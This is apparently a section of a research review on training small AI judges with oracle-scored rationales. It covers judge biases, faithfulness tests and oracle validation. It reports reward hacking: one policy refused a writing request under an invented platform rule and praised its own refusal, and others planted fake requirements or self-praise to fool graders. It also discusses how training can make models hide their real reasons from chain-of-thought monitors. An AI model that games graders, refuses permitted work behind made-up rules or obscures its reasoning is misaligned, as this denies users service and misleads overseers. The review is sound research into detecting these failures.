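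Human explanations don't entirely remove the strong model's influence, because a language model usually has to process them. *EnGRICH* (2026), which trains judges with human critiques, uses GPT-5.5 to turn HelpSteer3 feedback into a checklist and scores critiques by their F1 overlap with it. A judge that makes five claims and fully matches three of four checklist items scores 0.67. If GPT-5.5 had left out one of the matched items, the same critique would match two of three and score 0.50. Every judge in the comparison faces the same checklist, but judges that give the kinds of reasons GPT-5.5 tends to keep have an advantage. GPT-5.5 still has a narrower influence than if it invented the reasons, and people can check the checklist against the original comments fairly quickly.

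### What strong models favour

Most measurements of bias in strong models come from tests in which the models compare answers. These measurements apply directly when a strong model labels pairs of answers, but only by analogy when it scores rationales.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, with authorship hidden. The paper measures self-preference as the average rank an answer received from the other seven models minus the rank its own author gave it. If the others rank an answer fourth on average and its author ranks it second, the difference is +2. Because both ranks are for the same answer, a model that writes good answers doesn't appear biased just for ranking them highly.

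All eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, favoured their own answers, with an average difference of +1.22 places. Part of this difference arises because a model that moves its own answer up also pushes the others down. If all eight shift their own answers equally, the shift is about 1.07 places. The preference persisted without a grading rubric, and naming each answer's author reduced it by only 0.094 places. It was smaller in simulated consultations with patients, between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

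Models also favour answers from their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,312 comparisons by four older families of open models. Answers received 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge in their own family than from the other judges. The judges also favoured text they could predict more easily. Accounting for this cut the estimated family effect by 61%, though that doesn't prove predictability was the cause.

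GRPO would remove part of such a preference, because the same judge writes all the rationales in a group, and raising all their scores equally has no effect on training. But the oracle may still prefer the rationales that sound most like its own writing. Training would then make the judge write more like the oracle without improving the reasons it gives.

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports self-preference in all the multimodal judges it tested, with a relatively strong effect in Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also finds that supplying references significantly affected the bias in most cases, so figures from comparisons without references may poorly predict the bias of an oracle that has one.

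Length bias seems to be mainly a problem with cheaper models, so a developer who saves money on the checker may be accepting more of it. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, built answers from known numbers of true and false statements and gave some of them authoritative-sounding clauses that added no content. In pairs with equal content, GPT-4o-mini preferred the elaborated answer every time. It penalised obvious filler, so it was apparently responding to the appearance of substance rather than the word count. On the researchers' scale, this preference was +1.78 for Llama-3.1-8B and +0.98 for GPT-4o-mini, but only +0.14 for GPT-5.1 and +0.05 for Claude Opus 4.8.

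Stronger models still have position bias. When two answers are equally good, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 would choose the one shown first an estimated 72% and 80% of the time, respectively. The Opus figure is very uncertain because it comes from a single set of 30 answers. This bias matters most when a strong model labels pairs, because an oracle that scores one rationale at a time has no order to bias it.

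### Swapping answers and combining oracles

The usual remedy for position bias is to show each pair in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, the verdict changed in 55.4% of cases, so this remedy would turn more than half of the comparisons into ties and lose any real preferences among them. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead adds up the probabilities the model gives each outcome in the two orders. If the model gives answer A a 70% chance when A comes first and 45% when A comes second, with no chance of a tie, the totals are 1.15 for A and 0.85 for B, so A wins. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, this method reduced the share of answer sets with circular or otherwise incompatible preferences from 15.22% to 4.40%.

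Swapping the order of the answers doesn't correct a judge's bias toward longer ones. When Xu and colleagues took a majority vote over both orders, the judge identified the best answers no more often than before, because the longer answer is longer in either order.

Using oracles from several model families helps with preferences that differ between families. Awuni and colleagues found that changing which families sat on a panel altered 18.5% of outcomes relative to a balanced panel. A panel does much less about preferences that its members share. If three oracles each have the acceptance rates in the earlier table, make mistakes independently, and decide by majority vote, they wrongly reject 2.8% of valid short rationales, compared with 10% for a single oracle. But if half of all rationales are valid, long ones still pass 61% of the time and short ones 50%. The panel triples the cost and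 removes most of the random error, but leaves about three-quarters of the advantage for length. Real models probably share some mistakes, which would make the vote even less effective.

### Judges that learn from a teacher's labels and reasoning

The most detailed study of what small judges take from a strong model concerns labelling and imitation, not scored rationales. In March 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, treated GPT-OSS-120B as the standard of correctness and ran the following experiment:

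1. GPT-OSS-120B gave answers a score from 0 to 9, which produced about 164,000 training examples.
2. Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned to predict these scores. Some gave a score immediately. Others first learned to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning, then trained with GRPO on a reward for coming close to its score.
3. The judges supervised the training of policies from three starting models.
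4. GPT-OSS-120B graded the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

GPT-OSS-120B never scored the judges' reasoning, so it was a labeller and a teacher but not an oracle in the sense used here.

Policies trained with non-reasoning judges learned to hack the reward. Most reached the top score from their own judge while GPT-OSS-120B rated them lower and lower. Policies trained with the 4B and 8B reasoning judges earned high scores from both their own judge and GPT-OSS-120B. They improved slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then suddenly sped up.

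The jump came from answers that tricked GPT-OSS-120B. When asked for at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, for example, a Llama-3.1-8B policy refused and claimed that platform rules forbade essays. It then wrote a line marking the end of its response, praised its own refusal, and invented a rule banning what the user had requested. GPT-OSS-120B treated the invented rule as genuine and gave the refusal 9 out of 9. The policy used this strategy consistently in the 100 examples the researchers read. The grading instructions already contained rules against such tricks, and several attempts to strengthen them failed.

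The trick also misled a judge that was not used in training. On Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares answers, the Llama policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on hard prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. It added invented requirements to the user's request, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat those requirements as real. Policies trained from the other two starting models scored lower on the benchmark.

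Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges on GPT-OSS-120B's scores alone, without its reasoning. Policies still learned to exploit these judges, but GPT-OSS-120B did not give the policies high scores. The 4B judges agreed with GPT-OSS-120B almost equally well whether they were trained with its reasoning (85.9, where 100 is perfect) or without it (85.1), so a test of the judges' accuracy would hardly have distinguished them.

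The researchers conclude that a judge needs access to the strong model's reasoning to be effective. They measure effectiveness by how highly GPT-OSS-120B rates the resulting policies, and the Llama policy earned its ratings by refusing to do the work. Access to the reasoning may have helped because the judges learned to imitate GPT-OSS-120B closely enough to make the same errors, so responses that the small judge wrongly rated highly also got high ratings from the large one. GPT-4.1's mistakes suggest that some of these errors are common to several language models and would occur even without imitation.

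*Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favoured models trained on the judges' own outputs in most of the pairings it tested, and that the smallest trained models benefited most. It suggests that small models may mainly pick up recurring surface features, such as format. A small judge that imitates a strong model's rationales might likewise learn their layout and phrasing more easily than the strong model's judgment.

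When the oracle only scores rationales, the judge has much less to copy, often just a yes or no. But the judge writes many rationales and learns from the ones that pass, so it can learn what the oracle rewards even if the oracle would never write that way. RM-NLHF's judge learned to repeat its critiques like this, with no example to imitate. Since GPT-OSS-120B is also R-Align's checker, it would be worth testing whether it passes rationales that invent a user requirement. The checker sees the prompt and a reference, which may make it less likely to do so. None of these studies tested inheritance directly by training the same judge under oracles with different known biases and measuring which bias it acquired.

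### The limits of correcting for bias

A developer who suspects a length bias might try to estimate it and subtract it. Xu and colleagues show why comparisons alone can't support this. Their model of a judge's choice between answers $a$ and $b$, with $a$ shown first, is

$$P(a \text{ wins}) = \sigma\big(\theta_a - \theta_b + c\,(x_a - x_b) + \kappa\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is an answer's quality, $x$ is 1 if the answer is elaborated and 0 if it is terse, $c$ is the judge's bias towards elaboration, and $\kappa$ is its bias towards the first answer. Adding any number $\delta$ to the quality of every elaborated answer and subtracting $\delta$ from $c$ leaves every predicted probability unchanged. It is therefore impossible to determine from the comparisons whether the judge is biased towards elaboration or the elaborated answers are better. Collecting 26 times as many comparisons didn't help.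 The position bias $\kappa$ can be estimated because the same two answers appear in both orders.

The oracle in the earlier example presents the same difficulty. It could accept 64% of long rationales and 50% of short ones without any length bias, if 67.5% of the long rationales and 50% of the short ones were valid. A developer therefore can't tell from the acceptance rates alone whether the oracle favours length.

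Statistical software still produces an estimate of $c$, but only by assuming something, usually that quality is unrelated to length. Where the researchers had made this true by design, the correction added 20 to 32 percentage points to the share of the best answers found, across five cheap judges. On a set of summaries where people tended to prefer longer ones, it lowered that share from 52% to 43%.

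Training a judge to ignore length requires a similar assumption, because the developer has to decide beforehand which differences shouldn't matter. Length does matter when the user asks for a short reply. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) train a judge on examples that vary the order, length or format of the answers, or the model that supplied the reasoning, while keeping the meaning the same. They claim to reduce only selected biases. Leaving out this stage lowered an 8B judge's agreement with human labels only slightly, from 76.8% to 75.7%.

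Xu and colleagues found two better methods. One is to show the judge the same content at two lengths, so that quality can't explain a difference in its response. A developer could adapt this to an oracle by rewriting a few hundred rationales in short and long versions with identical claims and having the oracle score both. The oracle in the example would accept the long version 8 percentage points more often when the claims were valid and 20 percentage points more often when they were not. The developer could then set a word limit on rationales or choose another oracle.

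The other is to collect a few trusted comparisons and apply a correction only if the corrected scores agree with them at least as well as the uncorrected scores do. With ten or more comparisons, this rule never approved a harmful correction in 6,000 trials for each sample size, although the data can't rule out harmful approvals in up to 6% of answer sets. Even with 40 comparisons, it approved only 59% of the corrections on sets where the length preference was spurious. When the scores come from an oracle, the trusted comparisons should preferably come from people, since a second language model may have the same bias toward long rationales.

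## Whether a rewarded rationale shows how the judge decided

Even an oracle with no length bias can leave a judge that prefers long answers, because the oracle reads only what the judge writes. Suppose the oracle never makes a mistake, and approves a rationale only when it gives the reasons that decided the matter for the human annotators. It is tempting to conclude that the judge decided for those reasons too. Set out in full, the argument is:

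1. The oracle approved the judge's rationale.
2. The oracle approves only rationales that give good reasons for the verdict.
3. The judge reached its verdict because of the reasons in its rationale.
4. Therefore, the judge reached its verdict for good reasons.

The oracle's approval of a judge's reasons doesn't show that the judge used those reasons to decide. The judge reads both answers before it writes anything, so it can pick one first and then write whatever reasons the oracle tends to accept. The reward depends only on the text and the verdict, so a judge that does this gets the same reward as one that weighed the reasons and wrote the same words.

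Whether the rationale shows how the judge decided matters because the policy learns from the verdicts and never sees the rationales. If the judge picks the longer answer and then finds something good to write about it, the policy learns to write long answers. The outcome reward partly prevents this because such a judge loses reward when the label favours the shorter answer. But when the label also favours the longer answer, neither the oracle nor the label distinguishes this judge from one that decided for the reasons it gave.

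### Faithfulness and how to test it

A rationale is faithful if it accurately reflects why the judge gave its verdict. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition for a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer. *CoT Monitoring* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a stricter standard, under which a "fully faithful" chain of thought also omits no significant part of the underlying reasoning. Verdict consistency is a weaker property than either kind of faithfulness.

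A pair of answers from Wang, Wang and colleagues shows how a test could work. The prompt asks for a comforting message to a friend who has lost his job. Answer A acknowledges how hard this must be and offers to meet for coffee. Answer B tells him that "everything happens for a reason" and that he shouldn't stress too much. The human critique favours A because B dismisses the friend's feelings.

Now imagine two judges that both choose A and write the same rationale: "B brushes aside the friend's feelings, while A takes them seriously." The first judge decided for that reason. The second chose A because it is longer, at 60 words against 48. A developer could try four tests on them:

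| Test | Judge that decides on sympathy | Judge that decides on length |
|---|---|---|
| The oracle compares the rationale with the human critique | Approves | Approves |
| Another model reads the rationale without the verdict | Recovers A | Recovers A |
| Kind sentences of equal length replace B's dismissive ones | Often stops choosing A | Still chooses A |
| Padding makes B longer than A but no kinder | Still chooses A | Switches to B |

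Only the last two tests distinguish the judges. In both, the developer changes the answers and gets a new verdict. The replacement sentences must be as long as the originals, or the edit would change length as well as sympathy. A real judge's verdict varies from one sample to the next, so the developer would need several verdicts on each version and many pairs.

The developer could instead edit the rationale by deleting the sentence about the friend's feelings, or reversing it so that it blames A, and then have the judge continue from there to a verdict. If the verdict changes, the judge was relying on that sentence. If it doesn't, the result is ambiguous, because the judge can still see both answers. It may have decided on first reading because of B's dismissive tone and then reported that reason truthfully, in which case deleting the sentence might not change the verdict.

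Editing the answers has a weakness too, because a judge with three good reasons for a verdict may not change it when an edit removes one of them. Editing is still the better test for a short critique because it checks whether the reason itself affects the verdict, not only whether the sentence stating it does.

### Measuring whether a model uses its reasoning

Yu and colleagues studied reasoning models in general, not judges, but their two measures resemble the tests above. The first is Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR). For a question $q$, reasoning of $T$ tokens and a final answer $y$, they cut the reasoning off after $k$ tokens and force the model to answer. If $p_k$ is the probability it then gives to $y$, and $p_T$ the probability after the full reasoning, then

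$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more. A CIR near zero means the model would have given the same answer without its reasoning.

Suppose a judge's rationale has four sentences, and the probability of its eventual verdict is 50%, 60%, 90% and 95% after each sentence in turn. With logarithms to base 2, the divergences from the final value are 0.21, 0.14, 0.01 and 0, and their average is 0.09. A judge whose probability is 95% after every sentence scores 0.

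The first judge's score looks low because it had only two options. Even a judge that stays at 50% until its last word and then becomes certain scores only about 0.31, whereas a model solving an open-ended puzzle can start near 0% and score close to 1. A threshold chosen for puzzles would therefore make many judges appear to ignore their own reasons. Yu and colleagues prioritized tasks with more than two possible answers.

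Their second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), uses GPT-4o-mini as a verifier. They delete the final answer from the reasoning wherever it appears word for word. The verifier then predicts the answer from the remaining reasoning twice, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two predictions agree and 0 if they differ.

SR doesn't compare either guess with the model's own answer, so reasoning that misleads the verifier the same way twice still scores 1. Applying SR to a judge would need some changes. The "question" would include both answers, and deleting the verdict "A" wherever it appears would also remove the name of answer A from the reasons. With only two options, a verifier that guessed at random would score about 0.5.

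The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B as the main model and covered 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically scored puzzles. Training with an outcome reward improved accuracy, but CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1, so the model's answer was largely fixed before it started reasoning.

Yu and colleagues then trained the same model to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, this version was about 5 percentage points more accurate on average than the one that reasoned. On tasks where either measure had ended higher, the version that reasoned was 18 points more accurate. This is good evidence that the low scores identified reasoning that wasn't helping.

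Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. SR fell in 63% of the tasks with smaller gains. Judges usually gain far less than 50 points from outcome-reward training (Qwen3-14B gained 1.4 points on HelpSteer3), so if the pattern carries over, their rationales may get worse on these measures.

### Adding CIR or SR to the reward

Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to have the model imitate a few examples of reasoning by o3-mini, a stronger model, before reinforcement learning. On eight tasks where CIR and SR had been close to zero, the approximate values at the end of training were:

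| Examples imitated | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy on these tasks levelled off at about 30% without examples and reached roughly 50–63% with the larger example sets. The examples contained reasoning but no final answers in the answer field, so the model mainly learned how to work through the task.

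The second remedy used no expert examples. It added one of the measures to the outcome reward:

$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha\,\text{SR} \qquad \text{or} \qquad R = R_{\text{outcome}} + \beta\,\text{CIR}$$

They measured CIR at every tenth percentile of the reasoning instead of at every token to save computation. A weight of 1 worked best for both bonuses. Each bonus raised its own measure and generally the other, while accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone. Because a model could inflate its SR score by copying the question into its reasoning, they also scored the results with a stricter version of SR that deleted paraphrases of the question, and the improvement remained.

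The most encouraging result for judges is that rewarding SR also raised CIR, meaning that the trained model relied more on its own reasoning. SR comes from an outside model that reads the text, much as an oracle does, so this result gives some support to the missing premise. But an SR bonus rewards reasoning that leads clearly to an answer, while an oracle rewards reasons that match a reference, which a judge can learn to recite. A CIR bonus might also teach a judge to sound undecided for as long as possible. A more direct test would be to train one judge with an oracle and another without, then compare their CIR and their responses to edited answers.

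### The critique and the thinking before it

Many judges think at length before writing the critique that the oracle reads. Wang, Wang and colleagues use "process" to mean only the critiques, not the full reasoning. If the judge makes its choice during the thinking, the critique may justify that choice afterwards rather than record how the judge made it.

Training still changes the thinking, because GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in an output. Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*, found that training against a monitor that sees only a model's output can make its chain of thought less revealing. They describe two ways this happens:

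- A model that learns to make its output look safe may generalise and make its thinking look safe as well.
- Safe-looking thinking makes a safe-looking output more likely, so training reinforces the two together.

The same could happen to a judge. If its thinking begins "A is longer, so probably A", its critique may mention length, which the oracle rejects. If it writes only about sympathy in its thinking, its critique passes more often. Training then favours the second kind of thinking, whether or not sympathy affected the judge's decision. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note on the same problem, suggests using separate models for the thinking and the output. Here, one model would think through the pair and another would write the critique, and only the second would learn from the oracle's score.

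Other parts of training may also affect whether a model's reasoning matches its output. Golechha, Black and Bloom, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, compared two runs in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks. Only the run with a penalty for drifting from the original model produced reasoning that didn't match the output. GRPO normally includes such a penalty. Two runs are too few to show that the penalty was the cause, but a developer could easily repeat the comparison on a judge.

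### What training on the reasoning can hide

The case for scoring the rationale is that it can become uninformative if left alone. Outcome rewards made the reasoning vaguer in many of Yu and colleagues' tasks, and Wang, Liu and colleagues found that judges went back to citing evidence from the answers once training rewarded their reasons. A developer who doesn't supervise the rationale, hoping to keep it honest, may end up with vague phrases that reveal little about how the judge decided.

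The objection is that scoring rationales can train a judge to stop stating a bad reason while it still decides by that reason. Suppose all eight outputs in a group correctly choose A, but only because A is longer. Seven rationales cite sympathy and the eighth cites length, so the oracle approves the seven and rejects the eighth. Under R-Align's formula with GRPO, the seven get an advantage of +0.38 each and the eighth gets −2.65. Training then makes the judge less likely to cite length but does nothing to weaken its preference for length, because all eight verdicts were the same. With an outcome reward alone, every advantage would be zero, and this group would not make the judge less likely to cite length.

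Developers of AI agents worry about this because they read chains of thought to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) notes, as an example, that a model that states its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that does not. *CoT Monitoring* reports that GPT-4o caught far more cheating in coding tasks when it could read the agent's reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs, even though nobody had shown the reasoning to be fully faithful.

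How much scoring it takes to do damage is uncertain. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses an incident in which graders had access to the chains of thought of several OpenAI models during training. This affected 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found that access made no measurable difference to the rewards the graders gave, and that its score for how well a monitor can read the models stayed fairly constant. Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed that serious damage was unlikely.

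But the review notes that the evidence couldn't rule out a small, targeted effect. If a model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts and the grader penalized only those mentions, the model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while the average scores stayed the same. Similarly, if a judge rarely admitted to bad reasons, those admissions could disappear without changing the average scores.

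### How far the concern applies to a judge

In September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, initial guidelines for the evidence developers should have before continuing a large reinforcement learning run. The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that OpenAI recommends hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring.

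The recommendation applies most directly to the judge's own grading. When a judge supervises a policy that thinks before it answers, the developer should show the judge only the final answers. Otherwise, the policy may learn to write thinking that gets higher scores from the judge.

OpenAI's concern applies less directly to an oracle that grades the judge. The critique is part of the output the developer wants from the judge, so it can be graded like an essay. The judge's thinking is closer to what OpenAI wants to protect. That is a reason to have the oracle score only the critique, as RM-NLHF does for its process reward, even though training on the critique may also change the thinking.

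Unscored thinking may not stay informative for long. A judge can disguise its reasons there only if it can control what it writes. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models were bad at this, which OpenAI found reassuring. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) had found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can both increase this control. Judges such as STEP-GRM's go through both kinds of training. OpenAI cautions that its measures are imperfect but expects chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models improve.

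A judge is also much easier to test than an agent. An agent might cheat once in thousands of long tasks, in circumstances nobody thought to recreate, so its reasoning may be the only warning. A judge compares two answers and returns one verdict, so a developer can edit the answers and run it again as often as the budget allows. If padding the losing answer changes the verdict, length affects the judge's decision, whatever its critique and thinking contain. But the developer has to know which features to edit, and an unpolished rationale is one of the few places where they might find a shortcut nobody had suspected.

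## How the oracle is validated

Editing the answers and rerunning the comparison tests the judge. The oracle needs tests of its own, because training treats its score as correct. Four kinds of test are available, and they establish different things:

- Agreement with people shows how often the oracle is right about rationales like those in the sample.
- Replacing the oracle shows whether a result depends on one particular model. Two oracles can agree and both be wrong.
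- Planted errors show whether the oracle catches flaws that the developer already knows to look for.
- Repeating the audit late in training shows whether the oracle is still right after the judge has adapted to it.

### Agreement with people

Lai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, the oracle in their benchmark, on 53 HelpSteer3 pairs for which Qwen3-14B had reached the correct verdict. Human annotators decided whether each rationale agreed with the reference, and Gemini's decisions had an F1 of 0.9044 when compared with theirs.

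This doesn't mean that Gemini agreed with the annotators 90.44% of the time. If $a$ is the number of rationales that both accepted and $d$ the number on which they disagreed, the F1 for accepted rationales is

$$F_1 = \frac{2a}{2a + d}$$

The formula leaves out rationales that both Gemini and the annotators rejected. With 53 rationales, no values of $a$ and $d$ give 0.9044, so Lai and colleagues probably averaged this F1 with the F1 for rejected rationales. The average is 0.9044 if Gemini and the annotators both accepted 27 rationales, both rejected 21 and disagreed on 5. Swapping the 27 and the 21 gives the same average, but Gemini rejected 40% of this judge's rationales for correct verdicts across HelpSteer3, which is closer to 21 out of 53 than to 27.

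That makes 48 agreements out of 53, or 90.6%. With so few items, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 80% to 96%, so Gemini might misjudge anywhere from about 4% to 20% of rationales. RM-NLHF's test was also small, with 49 critiques.

The table compares this split with an invented one that has the same accuracy. Its last column is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

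Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side accepts. Two of the five disagreements go one way and three go the other.

| | Both accept | Both reject | Accuracy | F1, accepted | F1, averaged | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable split | 27 | 21 | 90.6% | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Invented split | 45 | 3 | 90.6% | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.49 |

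The ordinary F1 is higher in the second row, although Gemini and the annotators agree on only three of the eight rationales that either rejected. In training, the rejections distinguish an oracle from a plain outcome reward. On the probable split, people rejected between 21 and 26 rationales, and Gemini also rejected 21 of these, or between 81% and 100% of those in the sample.

Using only correct verdicts was reasonable, since R-Align gives wrong ones no reward whatever the oracle decides. A bigger limitation is that all the rationales came from one judge that R-Align hadn't yet trained. All the references came from a dataset with human comments, so the study didn't cover pairs for which Gemini had to infer the reasons from a label. The study also tested Gemini, but GPT-OSS-120B did the checking during training. If GPT-OSS-120B agreed with Gemini on 85% of rationales and Gemini agreed with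 people on 90%, GPT-OSS-120B could agree with people on anything from 75% to 95%, depending on how much the disagreements overlapped.

When an oracle gives grades instead of a yes or no, researchers often report its correlation with human grades. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, explains that correlation isn't enough, because a model that marks every answer two points too low can correlate perfectly with people and still fail answers that they would pass. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 models reached a correlation of 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 also did well enough on kappa to count as human-level. The effect of a constant offset depends on the reward formula. If the grade enters the reward directly, GRPO removes the offset by subtracting the group mean, but a pass mark, such as RM-NLHF's threshold of 0.5, turns the offset into wrong decisions.

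### Why agreement on averages isn't enough

When Wang, Liu and colleagues replaced the model that does MetaJudge's matching, the judges' scores barely changed. The old and new scores had an $R^2$ of 0.983 and typically differed by 0.006.

Each of those scores is an average over as many as 1,000 pairs, and averaging hides disagreement. Suppose the two evaluators' scores for a single pair differ by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.19. With 1,000 pairs, the difference between their averages has a standard deviation of

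$$\frac{0.19}{\sqrt{1000}} \approx 0.006$$

which is the difference that Wang, Liu and colleagues observed. Their result is therefore compatible with typical disagreements of 0.19 on individual pairs, on a scale where the best models average about 0.4. The real disagreements could be much smaller, but the averages can't show it. In GRPO, eight rationales about the same pair may differ by less than 0.19, so a new evaluator could change which of them training reinforces.

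Wang, Liu and colleagues also compared model rankings on HelpSteer3 with those on their creative-writing pairs, which different people had annotated. The rank correlation was 0.85, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose to first place in creative writing. This is decent evidence that the measure captures more than one group's taste, though it too concerns averages.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, measured how well AI judges agreed with users on individual votes and on the overall ranking of systems. Five models judged pairs of answers from nine AI systems in 4,000 conversations where a user had already voted for one answer in the pair. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked the nine systems in almost the same order as the users did, with a Kendall correlation of 0.89, where 1 means an identical order. Its kappa on individual votes was 0.30. Some of the gap between its ranking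 and vote agreement is due to noise in the votes, since each conversation had a single voter. For GPT-6 Luna, the correlation between rankings was 0.17.

Han and Kim also asked whether a conclusion is safer when a second provider's model confirms it. They looked at 23 pairs of systems for which the users' votes showed a clear winner:

| Source of the conclusion | Pairs with a conclusion | Correct |
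|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |

Haiku and Flash-Lite made the same mistake, so checking one against the other added nothing. Luna's conclusions were more reliable when Haiku confirmed them, but requiring confirmation left 15 of the 23 comparisons without an answer. Without human votes, a developer couldn't tell whether agreement between two models made a conclusion more reliable or reflected a shared mistake.

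Models can also agree with one another more than people do without being more accurate. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three models scored legal reasoning about European Court of Human Rights cases and agreed far more than three human annotators did. GPT-5.5 matched the human ranking most closely, with a correlation of only 0.33.

### Three oracles on the same 45 answers

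*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie et al., 2026) examines individual decisions. Its benchmark consists of questions that nobody can honestly answer from the evidence supplied. One calls for a single definitive probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, although the evidence contains no prevention trials and gives no such number. A model writes a rubric for each question, and a second model, the attacker, writes an answer designed to score well on it. A third model grades this answer and an honest one against the rubric. The oracle compares the attacker's answer with a certificate, a written list of what an honest answer must and must not claim. The rubric counts as exploited if the attacker's answer scores at least as high as the honest one and the oracle finds a violation.

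This oracle checks answers, while the oracles in R-Align and RM-NLHF check rationales. The tasks are similar, though, because in each case a model compares a text with a written standard.

In September 2026, Qin and colleagues froze the rubrics, answers, certificates and grades for 45 difficult questions and changed only the oracle:

| Oracle | Exploited rubrics, out of 45 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 |
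| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 |
| All three agree | 15 |
| At least two agree | 28 |
| At least one | 36 |

If these had been rationales in R-Align's training, Opus 5 would have let 30 of them earn a reward and GPT-5.6 Sol only 11.

Before the swap, one of the researchers rated 40 answers without seeing the Opus oracle's decisions and agreed with it on 38 (kappa 0.89). This result gave little reason to expect that another oracle would find more than twice as many violations. However, the 40 answers were different texts from the 45, so the human ratings can't show which oracle was right about those.

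Qin and colleagues give several reasons not to treat the highest or lowest count as the true one. GPT-5.6 Sol comes from the same company as the attacker, GPT-5.5. Gemini 3.8 Flash is a lighter class of model, and all three ran on their providers' default settings. The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of provider, ability and configuration. It used one rubric writer and one attacker, and each oracle judged each text once.

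All three oracles read the same certificates, so an error in a certificate could mislead them all. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected three of the 45 honest reference answers, and on inspection each had a real discrepancy. One left out the caution its certificate required about a small study from a single organisation. When explaining their decisions, the oracles sometimes stressed an answer's overall honesty and sometimes a requirement it hadn't met. But all three oracles' instructions already stated what an honest answer "MUST" do, so a lack of mandatory wording can't simply explain their disagreement. Qin and colleagues don't identify its cause.

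Running Opus 5 again through a different interface produced another total of 15, but only because four changed decisions, two in each direction, cancelled out.

### Planting errors

Developers can use planted errors to test an oracle without having to decide which oracle to believe. They take a rationale known to be sound, add a known error and check whether the oracle detects it.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues' *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is a useful guide to which mistakes to plant. They trained policies on scores from a checker that compared answers with a rubric, and found 53,447 cases in which the checker credited a criterion that three stronger models all rejected. In 36.0% of these cases, the answer met only part of the criterion. In 34.6%, the checker credited something the answer never stated, and in 29.4% it accepted a loose match. As a checker,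 GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the three types were almost the same.

*AdvancedIF* (2025) suggests planting another flaw, a claim in the response that it followed all the instructions. In early training runs, policies learned to add such claims, which misled the checker. Adding two criteria that instructed the checker to look for such tricks solved the problem in those experiments, but similar instructions did not stop invented rules from fooling GPT-OSS-120B in the study of reasoning judges.

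For the packed-lunch pair, suppose the reference says that B contains peanuts and the boy is allergic to them. A developer could plant these flaws:

| Flaw | Damaged rationale |
|---|---|
| Half the reason is missing | "A is better because B contains peanuts, which are high in fat." |
| The fault is never stated | "A is better because it takes the allergy into account." |
| A related fault replaces the real one | "A is better because B contains shellfish, a common allergen." |
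| Self-praise | "A is better because it is shorter. This rationale covers every decisive factor." |

The set also needs sound rationales in unfamiliar wording, because otherwise an oracle that rejected everything would get a perfect score. An oracle that catches all 100 examples of one flaw could still miss up to about 4% of other cases of that flaw.

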